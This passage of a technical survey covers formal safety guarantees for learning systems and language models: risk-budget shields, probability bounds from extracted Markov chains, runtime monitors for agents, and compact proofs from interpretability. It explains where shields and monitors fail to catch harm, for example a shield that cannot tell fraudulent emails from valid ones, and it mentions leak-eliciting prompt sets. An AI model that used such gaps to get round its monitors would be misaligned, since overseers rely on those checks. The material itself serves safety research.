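Cardas, Perotin and Simon (2026), in *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals*, get an expected ratio of 1.478 without any forecast. Their skier receives a signal at a uniformly random moment in the season. The ratio depends on that assumption, so unlike the robustness limits, it would not hold for a signal with arbitrary timing.

### Shields

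The invented heater can also have such a guarantee. Suppose an engineer adds a device that turns the heater on whenever the temperature is below 18.5 °C and otherwise leaves the decision to the network. A room at 18.5 °C or above cannot cool below 18 °C before the next reading, and a room below 18.5 °C warms up because the heater is on. The room therefore never falls below 18 °C, whatever the network outputs.

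Researchers call such a device a shield. With the network from the original example, the shield would never intervene, because the temperature in that room never falls below 18.8 °C.

The simplest shields block every action that could lead to a violation. In a probabilistic system, this may block almost every action, since many useful actions carry a tiny risk. A modeller can instead allow violations up to a total probability p, but then the shield must track risk.

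*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent can take a safe action or a risky one that fails with probability 0.1. The third state fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. One risky action gives a total failure probability of 0.19, and two give 0.271. If the limit is 0.2, a shield that bases its decisions only on the current state allows the risky action both times, because the risk from each state onward can still be kept to 0.19. Many practical shields work this way, and Heck and colleagues point out that they do not guarantee the limit.

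Heck and colleagues prove that even a shield that uses the history of the run cannot both guarantee a limit on risk and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a safe action and a fatal one. If the probability of a fatal outcome may be at most 0.5, the agent's policy may choose the fatal action in either room, but not in both. When the agent chooses the fatal action in the first room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second, so it must either block some safe policies or allow an unsafe one.

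### Violation budgets

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by making the agent divide up its permitted risk in advance. The agent starts with a violation budget of p. Before each step, it chooses an action and assigns a budget to each possible next state. In the two-room example, it can assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, for an average of 0.5. The shield then allows the fatal action only in the first room.

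The transition probabilities may be uncertain, so the shield uses ambiguity sets, as in the previous section. Let B(s) be an upper bound on the probability of a violation from state s if the agent acts as safely as possible and the adversary picks the worst transitions. Robust dynamic programming computes this bound. If the current budget is y, the agent may choose action a and next budgets v(t) if

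v(t) ≥ B(t) for every state t, and

max over γ in Γ(s, a) of Σ γ(t) v(t) ≤ y.

If the agent picks its action at random, the left-hand side of the second condition, averaged over the agent's actions, must be at most y.

The proof of soundness is the same as for the robot near the cliff. The expected budget never rises and starts at no more than p, and the budget equals 1 once a violation has occurred, because B is 1 in violating states. The probability of a violation is therefore at most p. The agent also never gets stuck, because its budget is always at least B(s), so it can take the safest action and assign each next state t the budget B(t). Both results hold however the agent chooses among the permitted options.

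In the three-state example, B is 0.1 in every state and the budget starts at 0.2. If the agent takes the first risky action, its budget v for the next state must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9v ≤ 0.2, so v is at most 0.111. Taking a second risky action with certainty needs a budget of at least 0.19, so the shield blocks that, but the agent could still take the action with a probability of at most about 12%. If the agent acts safely first, it keeps its budget of 0.2 and may take the risky action in the second state.

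If B is exact and the model merges no states, the shield doesn't reduce the reward the agent can earn safely, because for every safe policy the shield permits one that earns the same reward. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Heck and colleagues, because their shields use only the agent's past and current choices and are given no budgets.

### Shielding an unknown environment

The shield can run on a smaller model of the environment. Two states may share an abstract state if they have the same available actions and meet the exact condition for preserving expected cost, with labels replacing costs and sets of distributions replacing single distributions. A label records a fact used in the safety requirement, such as "the ghost has caught the player". Like AlwaysSafe, the method can therefore ignore anything that affects only the reward. In a Pac-Man game, the abstraction drops the 2^28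 possible arrangements of coins and keeps 4,624 states that describe the positions and directions of the player and the ghost.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the method samples every abstract state and action in a simulator and computes Clopper–Pearson intervals with at least 95% joint confidence. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits stays within the limit p in the real environment, during and after training.

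Because samples alone cannot rule out a transition, the method assumes either that the possible transitions are known or that each has at least some minimum probability m. Under the second assumption, once the lower bounds on the observed transitions' probabilities add up to more than 1 − m, less than m remains, so no other transition is possible.

The paper also limits how much reward the shield can cost. The proof requires every abstract history to determine the concrete one, and some policy must stay below the limit p by a margin κ, even under the worst transitions. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount is g, and the transition probabilities in the learned model are off by at most η in total variation. If B is exact for the learned model and equals the true lowest violation probability, the loss is at most

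2/(1 − g) · (g^T + Tη/(κ + Tη))

for any whole number T. With g = 0.99, κ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the best choice of T gives a loss of up to 159 out of a possible 200. With η = 0.0001, it is still 56. The limit goes to zero as the model improves, but it says little about realistic amounts of data.

The experiments are more informative about reward. They cover six tasks, five of which appear in the table.

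| Task | Requirement | Allowed probability of violation | States in the safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | keep a danger level at 20 or below | 50% | 2,222 |
| Grid with bombs | never step on a bomb | 50% | 225 |
| Grid with bombs and medics | after a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for one more | 1% | 4,950 |
| Pac-Man | avoid the ghost | 5% | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pac-Man | avoid the ghost | 50% | 4,624 |

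The robust shields met the required limits in the tests. As the number of samples grew, the agents' rewards approached those of agents whose shields used the true probabilities. Shields built from simple estimates without intervals often broke the limits when samples were few. With too little data, the robust method sometimes could not produce a shield, as in slippery Pac-Man, because no policy met the limit under the worst transitions in the intervals.

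The tests are too small to confirm the strictest limits. Each result comes from 45 episodes, 15 for each of three random seeds. A policy with a 3% chance of a violation per episode, three times the 1% limit, would get through all 45 without one about a quarter of the time. The evidence for safety is therefore the theorem, which needs a lot of data. At the largest sample size, 20,000 per state and action, sampling a single action in every abstract Pac-Man state takes about 92 million simulated steps. Some of those steps start next to the ghost, which is harmless in a simulator, but starting a physical machine in a similarly dangerous state could cause damage.

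Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead collect data and update the shield while the agent is learning. They assume the possible transitions are known but not their probabilities. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent may never collect the data that would show it to be safe. An optimistic shield allows the action, though its risk may exceed the limit. Their shields also ignore risk already taken, so even a cautious one does not guarantee that the agent stays within the overall limit.

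Heck and colleagues' shield keeps the guarantee when the model is known. It starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds actions the agent would have chosen, as long as the worst combination of permitted actions stays within the limit. Updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee. In the two-room example, a shield updated this way would permit the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered.

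### What the surroundings cannot enforce

A shield can only enforce a limit that some policy can meet. In the version of the room where someone may open a window, the daily chance of a violation is about 9% even if the heater is always on, so no shield can guarantee less. The guarantee also depends on the heater working and the room warming and cooling at the stated rates. It no longer holds if the heater breaks, just as the skier's limit fails if the shop raises the price of skis mid-season.

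Coarse models make shields block more actions than necessary. If the heater's shield received only the whole-degree bin, it would have to turn the heater on at every temperature in bin 18, because some of them lead to bin 17 when the heater is off. It would heat even a room at 18.9 °C, which could safely be left to cool.

The guarantee also covers only what the labels describe. Suppose a language model writes emails for a company, and a shield limits how many it sends and to whom. The shield can enforce both limits for any model, but its abstract states do not record what the emails say, so an accurate invoice and a fraudulent one to the same customer share an abstract state. The engineer could add the label "fraudulent", but the two emails would then need different abstract states, which requires a reliable way to tell them apart. Without one, the shield has to treat every email as possibly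 fraudulent, and it can guarantee that no fraudulent email goes out only by blocking all of them.

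## Probability bounds from Markov chains extracted from language models

A shield gets its guarantee by assuming that a language model could write anything. A tighter bound has to account for how likely the model is to write each text. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In principle, one could add up the probabilities of all the texts that break a rule, but there are far too many to go through.

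In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) keep the likely texts and group the rest together to form a Markov chain, which is an MDP without actions.

### Building the chain

Each state of the chain is the text the model has written so far for a particular input. Because each state contains its whole history, the chain automatically has the Markov property.

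The program expands the text one token at a time. Each token with a probability of at least 0.5% gets its own branch, and the combined probability of the other tokens goes to a sink, a state that the chain never leaves. A branch also ends in a sink if the probability of its whole text falls below 1 in 10,000, if it reaches 20 tokens without finishing, or if it breaks the grammar of the output. The program doesn't rescale the probabilities it keeps, so the probabilities of the finished texts and the sinks add up to 1.

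A standard tool called PRISM then works backwards through the tree. It gives each finished text a value of 1 if the text has the property and 0 otherwise. Each earlier state gets the average of the values of the states that follow it, weighted by their probabilities, and the value at the start is the extracted probability.

### The certified interval

Let E be the extracted probability of some property of finished outputs, P the model's true probability, and d the total probability in the sinks. Every text in the chain is one the model can write, with its true probability, so P is at least E. The only outputs missing from E are those that went to a sink, and at worst all of them have the property. Therefore

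E ≤ P ≤ E + d.

The upper bound treats the sinks the same way the adversary in an interval MDP would. If the property requires correct grammar and no continuation can repair broken grammar, d need not include the grammar sink.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes manufacturing plans in which shaping must come before finishing. It starts with casting, a shaping step, with probability 0.9 and with grinding, a finishing step, with probability 0.06. The other 0.04 goes to a sink. After casting, 90% of the probability leads to correctly ordered plans and the rest to sinks. After grinding, half leads to complete plans, all misordered, and half to sinks. In total, the chain assigns probability 0.81 to correctly ordered plans, 0.03 to misordered ones and 0.16 to sinks. The true probability of a misordered plan is therefore between 0.03 and 0.19.

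If the program had cut the grinding branch at the start, the extracted probability of a misordered plan would be 0, but the sinks would hold a probability of 0.19. The model could therefore still write a misordered plan, with probability at most 0.19.

### The manufacturing planner

Spieker and colleagues first tested the method on a small transformer with a vocabulary of 53 tokens, which turns a description of a part into a sequence of manufacturing steps. There are only 7,840 possible parts. The transformer's developers had released eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of the data. The table shows six of them.

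| Training share | Test accuracy | Mean proved probability of a complete plan | Parts with at least 90% proved correctly ordered | Median probability in the low-probability sink, before and after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0% | 0.929, 0.919 |
| 5% | 96.1% | 0.629 | 0.4% | 0.396, 0.313 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 25.2% | 0.163, 0.120 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 57.6% | 0.090, 0.067 |
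| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 97.1% | 0.048, 0.035 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 100% | 0.027, 0.021 |

Test accuracy is 100% at the 15% share and above, while the proved lower bound on the probability of a complete plan rises from 0.907 to 0.974. The two differ because accuracy measures only the plan the model writes when it always picks the most likely token, while the chain covers everything the model might write when it samples tokens according to their probabilities. At the 15% share, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.907 to 1, so the remaining 9.3% is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it.

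Lowering the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% raised the figure for the best model only from 0.975 to 0.981 on a sample of 200 parts. Spieker and colleagues call the remaining 1.9% irreducible and attribute it to valid alternative plans that are individually too unlikely to keep. But the chain doesn't contain those plans, so analyzing it cannot confirm that they are valid. A low enough threshold would also include them.

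At shares of 10% and above, the extracted probability of a misordered plan is zero for every test part. Because of the sinks, the average risk could still be as high as 15.5% for the 10% model and 2.6% for the 70% model. For the 70% model, the proof also shows that the risk is at most 10% on each of the 1,176 test parts.

When the chain contains a violation, a shortest-path algorithm finds the most likely one. For the 1% model, it found a plan with a probability of 0.35% that starts with grinding, before any shaping step. Always picking the most likely token would never produce this plan, so an accuracy test would miss it.

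Refinement reopens the cut branches that hold the most probability, five at a time. After five rounds on 50 parts per model, the median probability in the low-probability sink fell by about 27% for the 30% model but by only 1% for the 1% model. The 1% model is poorly trained and spreads its probability over so many small branches that reopening 25 of them makes little difference.

A user can also draw several plans and keep one that passes an ordering check. If each draw passes with probability at least p, at least one of N draws passes with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)^N. Spieker and colleagues applied this to the 1% model at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens more likely. With ten draws, the average chance of getting a correctly ordered plan rounded to 100%. A correctly ordered plan can still be wrong, however, and the ten draws included the reference plan only 56% of the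 time. The single most likely plan matched the reference 47% of the time.

For the 30% and 70% models at temperatures up to 1, at least 97% of test parts had a proven probability of 0.9 or more of being ordered correctly. This share dropped sharply at temperature 1.3. Higher temperatures also move more probability into the sinks, so the drop alone does not show that the models misorder more plans.

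### The molecule generator

The second test used a model that writes molecules as strings of characters, with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. The limits stayed the same, including the depth of 20 tokens. Across 200 short prompts, the chains averaged 13,150 states, and the average time per chain was 485 seconds to extract and 43 seconds to check. The chemistry program RDKit determined whether each complete string described a valid molecule.

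For 90 prompts, the chain contained at least one valid molecule. Across these prompts, complete outputs held 24.8% of the probability on average and valid molecules held 8.4%, so about 66% of the probability on complete outputs belonged to chemically invalid ones. For another 94 prompts, all the complete outputs in the chain were invalid, and for 16 the chain contained no complete outputs.

The 66% covers only the part of the distribution in the chain. About 75% of the probability for the 90 prompts went to sinks, so the bounds allow an average probability of a valid molecule from 8% to 84%. Spieker and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to outputs cut off at 20 tokens. But such outputs hold only 1.8% of the probability on average over all 200 prompts, so most of the gap must come from unlikely tokens, unlikely texts or broken grammar. Raising the depth limit alone would not close the gap.

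### Why long outputs and large vocabularies widen the interval

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) note in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that if every step keeps at least a share α of the probability, at least α^L remains after L tokens. If each step keeps 99%, the guaranteed share is about 82% after 20 tokens, 37% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000. The guarantee does not hold if a cap on the number of branches stops the program before it reaches α.

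An earlier tool by the team behind the planner study had this problem. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) kept the most likely tokens at each step until they covered 80% of the probability, up to a maximum of 15 tokens. For five tokens of output from Mistral-7B, this produced up to 260,000 states and took about 13 hours per property. In one result, a sentence about a player had a 3.65% probability of leaning towards male terms. Gross and colleagues describe such results as exact for the bounded process, which omits the cut branches. But keeping 80% at each of five steps may leave only 0.8^5, or 33%, of the total probability. Up to 67% may therefore be missing, and the figure for the model itself could be as high as about 70%. If the 15-token cap took effect, even more could be missing.

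A fixed threshold has a similar problem with large vocabularies. The planner's vocabulary has 53 tokens, so those below 0.5% can hold at most 52 × 0.5% = 26% of the probability at any step. With 2,700 tokens, all of them could be below the threshold.

A text's probability can fall quickly even when each token is likely. If a model always has two equally likely next tokens, each is far above the 0.5% threshold, but after 14 tokens every text has a probability of 1 in 16,384. That is below the limit of 1 in 10,000, so all the probability ends up in a sink. This limit keeps the chain small, because fewer than 10,000 texts of any given length can be above it, but it doesn't limit how much probability goes to the sink.

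### What can keep the interval narrow

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute the same kind of interval but always expand the most likely unfinished text first. They prove that no method that expands one text per model run needs fewer runs to resolve every text above a given probability, the tolerance. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on outputs of up to 16 or 32 tokens. The table shows the average interval width for Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models, on 300 prompts per task.

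| Decoding and tolerance | Insecure code: width | Model runs | Toxic text: width | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities, 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
| Original probabilities, 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| Original probabilities, 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |
| Restricted sampling, 0.001 | 0.011 | 305 | 0.036 | 304 |
| Always the most likely token, 0.001 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 17 |

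Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance takes five to seven times as many runs and narrows the bounds by at most about two fifths. Restricting the sampling narrows them much more. In the fourth row, the model uses a temperature of 0.7 and samples from at most 20 tokens, which together cover about 80% of the original probability. These settings give every other token a probability of exactly zero, so leaving those tokens out discards no probability. The bounds then hold only for a system deployed with the same settings.

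The program can also count some violations before a plan is complete. In the invented planner, a plan that starts with grinding is misordered whatever steps follow, so the program can count its full probability of 0.06 as misordered as soon as it reaches that step. This narrows the interval for misordered plans from 0.03–0.19 to 0.06–0.19. Wadhwa and colleagues use this shortcut for toxic text, where a later word cannot undo an earlier violation.

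Safe outputs are often harder to confirm because they can take many forms. In one experiment, a reasoning model decided to refuse a request in 301 of 500 sampled chains of reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues could prove that the answer was at least 90% likely to be safe in only one of those 301 cases. Most phrasings of a refusal are too unlikely to be expanded.

Merging texts that mean the same would collect this scattered probability in fewer states, but two refusals with the same meaning may still have different continuations. The merge is exact only if both lead to each group of later texts with the same probability. Proving that for a transformer would require analyzing the network itself, which none of the methods in this section attempts.

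### One-sided bounds and sampling

A partly built tree can still give a useful lower bound on risk. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses patterns in a model's internal values to search for harmful outputs. The patterns only guide the search, so the bound is valid even if they are misleading. In one test on a model with three billion parameters, sampling found no harmful outputs, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for their probability ran from 0 to 5.2%. With the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the search proved a lower bound of 0.00004% but gave no upper bound.

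Sampling gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation. If 3,000 independent outputs contain none, that probability is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, regardless of vocabulary size or output length. Unlike the interval from the tree, this limit has a small chance of being wrong.

Wadhwa and colleagues combined the two approaches. They drew 300 prompts at random from a set of 10,000 designed to make models reveal email addresses, and for each prompt tried to prove that the chance of a leak was above 10%. From the number of successes, they concluded with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, the chance of a leak is above 10% on at least 42% of the whole set. Each prompt's proof is certain apart from the model's numerical errors, but the 42% figure applies only to prompts drawn from that set.

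### Automata from recurrent networks

Other researchers build a small model from observed behaviour instead of expanding every likely text. Much of the early work was on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a list of internal numbers. In the 1990s, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles divided the possible values of these numbers into cells and recorded how a network moved from cell to cell. This produced a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that accepts or rejects each sequence.

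Spieker and colleagues contrast their method with later work by Gail Weiss and others, who adapted L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* builds an automaton from the answers to queries about whether particular sequences are accepted. A second kind of query checks whether the automaton classifies every sequence correctly, and if it doesn't, L* needs a counterexample to improve it. If both kinds of query are answered correctly, L* finds an exact automaton whenever a finite one exists.

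Running the network shows whether it accepts a given string, but not whether the extracted automaton agrees with it on every string. Weiss and others therefore compare the automaton with a coarse division of the network's internal values, and run the network on any string where the two disagree. Finding no disagreement doesn't prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent.

Random tests can provide a statistical bound on how often an automaton disagrees with the network. If a finished automaton disagrees on more than a share ε of sequences, it passes n fresh random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. After 3,000 passes, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the two disagree on less than 0.1% of sequences drawn in the same way. The automaton may still be wrong about every sequence of a rare kind, so a worst-case proof about the automaton does not prove the same bound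 for the network.

### Markov models of agents

An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and surroundings, so the model's token probabilities are not enough to predict what it will do. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns from recorded runs instead. An expert chooses some yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination becomes an abstract state. The monitor counts the moves between states to estimate their probabilities. In one example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from a state, or about 17%. During a new run, the monitor warns the agent or stops it when the estimated chance of staying safe falls too low.

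Wang and colleagues give a theorem under which the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. It covers runs on tasks drawn the same way as the recorded ones, by default uniformly from the possible inputs. It also assumes that the real system is a Markov chain over the abstract states. If that assumption is false, more data can make a wrong estimate more certain without correcting it, as happened with the machine with failure risks of 0.9 and 0.1.

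The theorem can also require a very large number of runs. The required number of visits to each state grows with the square of a factor that measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities affect the result. Wang and colleagues put this factor at 10 million to 100 million for self-driving cars, so their formula requires more than 10^15 visits to each state even with ε = 0.1. For this setting they switch to a weaker guarantee that covers only the monitored property, but their 30 runs per scenario are too few for a formal certificate.

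The monitor can still be useful in practice. In seven driving scenarios, it warned of every violation before it happened, in one case almost 16 seconds ahead at a setting that raised no false alarms. For household agents, adding warnings to the prompt cut unsafe behaviour by 65% while keeping 80% of the original task completion. These are averages measured on the tested tasks, not bounds.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, which also fits a Markov chain to agents' runs but adds statistical checks of the fit. It reports intervals that express the uncertainty from the limited number of runs. These intervals depend on the chain being a suitable model of the agent. The checks can reveal a poor fit, but passing them doesn't prove that the abstract states behave like a Markov chain, so TraceToChain doesn't provide a worst-case bound for the agent.

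## Turning explanations of a network into proofs about its performance

The Markov chains in the previous section came from a model's outputs, but an abstract model can also come from a network's weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the weights which algorithm the network has learned. A description of that algorithm is usually much simpler than the network, but it leaves things out, so it guarantees nothing about the network until someone bounds the effect of what is missing.

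In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn such a description into a proved lower bound on average accuracy. They write a program that computes a number from the network's weights, then prove that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy for any weights a network of this type could have. The bound therefore holds even if the description is wrong, although a bad description makes the bound low.

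To test a description of a network, interpretability researchers often set the parts it doesn't mention to zero or to their average values and check whether the network still works. A proof can't rely on typical values, so the program gives each unexplained part the value that hurts the network's performance most, a method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

The result is a bound on average accuracy, one of the four kinds of bound from the first section. Unlike a test score, it covers every possible input, but a network with a proved accuracy of 95% can still fail on 5% of inputs.

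### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention layer with a single head, no other hidden layers and 8,320 parameters. They trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, and the average accuracy over all possible inputs was 99.92%.

The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are 45, the 50 gets 99.4% of the attention, but it gets only 53% if the other three are 49.

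Copying a number raises its score by about 22 relative to the others. In the first case, 50 therefore beats 45 by about 21 points, but in the second it beats 49 by only about 1.5. The last number in the sequence also affects the scores directly, through a connection that bypasses attention. The description omits this effect because it is small, typically about 2.5 points, but in the second case 2.5 points in the wrong direction would change the answer. A proof that uses the worst case for this connection must count such a sequence as a failure, even if the network gets it right.

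### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64^4 sequences, about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the sequence would multiply the computation by more than 64.

A second proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For example, the network is correct on the sequence 5, 20, 50, 30 if it is correct on every sequence that uses only these numbers, keeps 50 as the largest and 30 as the last, and contains at most one of 5 and 20. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, and it uses the worst case for their order. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequence is.

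Faster proofs also find the worst case for each part of the network separately and add the results, which avoids going through every combination of three numbers. This can make the bound much less precise, because the separate worst cases may be impossible together.

Suppose that when the largest number is even, one part of the network adds 10 points to a score and another subtracts 10, and that when it is odd, neither does. The second part also always adds something between −1 and 1. The total always lies between −1 and 1, but adding the two parts' separate minimums gives 0 − 11 = −11. Intervals lost precision in the same way in the |x| example. We can fix this by moving the second part's average, which is −10 for even and 0 for odd, into the first part before taking the minimums. The first part is then always 0 and the second is at least −1, so the bound is −1, which is exact.

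Gross and colleagues combined shortcuts of this kind into 100 proof strategies, for a total of 102 with brute force and the cubic proof. The table shows average results for some of them across the 151 networks. The last column estimates how many separate numbers it would still take to describe the network's behaviour completely, given the structure that the proof uses. For brute force, that is one score for each of 64 possible answers to each of the 17 million sequences.

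| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Faster than cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Simplified attention and direct connection | 2 million | 61.0% | 8,000 |
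| Cheapest treatment of both | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Later proofs lose much more. The last three save little because they still have to multiply out the matrices for the copying step. Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for that step, and they suspect this is because they don't fully understand how the network does it.

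The simplified proofs treat attention as depending only on how large each number is. This simplification is more accurate for some of the trained networks than for others, and the bounds tend to be tighter where it is more accurate, even when the proofs are equally long. A proved bound can therefore be used to grade an explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods against standards from the philosophy of science, and consider compact proofs promising because they meet many of those standards.

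### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is that errors with no known pattern can accumulate. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and a single simple pattern describes the product almost perfectly. Simplifying each matrix separately would take less computation than computing the product, but Gross and colleagues found that this made the proved limit on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

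For example, suppose four error matrices, each 32 wide, have entries of equal size and random sign. Each entry of their product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum is typically about √32,768, or 181, times as large as a single term. A proof that doesn't use the signs must allow for all the terms having the same sign, so its bound is about 181 times larger than the typical sum. Each additional matrix multiplies this gap by about 5.7.

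A verifier could compute the signs, but that means multiplying out the matrices, which the short proof was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If they are right, knowing the algorithm a deep network has learned would not be enough to prove a useful bound, because the proof would still have to assume the worst about the leftover noise at every layer.

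### Group operations and modular addition

Explanations of networks that combine reorderings of objects were a useful test for compact proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount that two research teams studying this same task had published contradictory explanations. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross proposed a more complete explanation in 2024 and turned it into a proof. Their main networks take two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and output the result of applying one after the other. For 45% of the networks they trained, they proved an accuracy of at least 95%, about three times as fast as brute force. They got no useful bound from the earlier explanations.

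The networks that find the largest number have no ReLU neurons. In 2024, Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Jason Gross studied a layer of ReLU neurons in transformers trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up the areas of thin rectangles, one for each neuron. Mathematicians have long known how to bound the error of such approximations, so a proof can bound the layer as a whole instead of checking every neuron on every input.

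Each of these networks has a single layer of attention or hidden neurons and learned a small mathematical task. GPT-2 has about 15,000 times as many parameters as the networks that find the largest number. Ladner and Althoff's bounds apply to individual layers of GPT-2 and don't bound the accuracy of the whole model.

### Estimates that presume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions about the noise with typical ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has pursued this idea since 2022. Its methods treat quantities in a network as independent unless there is a reason not to.

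*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this probability by random testing would take about 10^18 samples, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about a million.

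10^−18 is an estimate, not a bound. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. Without further information, one in a million is also the lowest upper bound anyone can prove. Learning how the conditions are related can raise or lower the estimate, but a proved bound will remain true.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation, no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing with the same amount of computation. The algorithm has to derive its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose the structure suggests that the output is 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Random testing would estimate the average as 1. ARC's algorithm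 would stay close to one half, because nothing in the explanation connects the tested inputs to the untested ones.

The argument for the conjecture is that large deviations have causes. Suppose a circuit should output 1 half the time but does so only 49% of the time, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. Several parts of the circuit might share inputs, in which case the explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then only has to identify the ten bits, and the algorithm can try the combinations.

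Nobody has proved that suitable explanations always exist. ARC's related computational no-coincidence conjecture is roughly that if a network has a property too unlikely to be a coincidence, a short explanation can show why. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose certain wide random networks as a test case because the networks' outputs are almost independent.

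### Results for random networks

ARC's strongest results are for networks with random weights, before any training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of such a network when its inputs follow a bell curve. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers, much as a verifier passes intervals, without running the network on any input.

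The network from the interval example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows why the method has to record covariance. If x follows a standard normal distribution, each ReLU has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Adding the averages gives the exact average of y, 0.80. The true variance of y is 0.36, but treating the two ReLUs as independent gives 0.68, which is too high because they are never both positive. If the method also records their covariance, −0.16, it gets the correct variance, 0.68 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.36.

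More detailed versions also track relationships among three or four neurons, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with polynomial activation functions, their best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, provided the number of layers is fixed, the target error is small enough and the network is wide enough.

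In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions had a lower mean squared error than sampling for the same number of operations. The error was about 1,000 times smaller for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The current code also often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimised it for the hardware.

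The method did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that many samples could measure, with a relative error below 30%. It still outperformed the other methods tested at probabilities almost 10,000 times smaller than the samples could measure.

The theorem limits the average error over randomly drawn weights, so the error on a particular network can still be large if such networks are rare enough. Training doesn't draw weights at random, and an adversary could choose them to fool the method. Wu and colleagues list both cases as open problems.

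ARC's earlier work included trained language models. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton explains that methods using a model's internals estimate the probability of rare outputs better than ordinary sampling does. But importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling, did better still. ARC then moved to simpler random networks to develop the theory.

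Trained networks are harder to handle than random ones because training can make complicated relationships between neurons important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the random case to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much more difficult.

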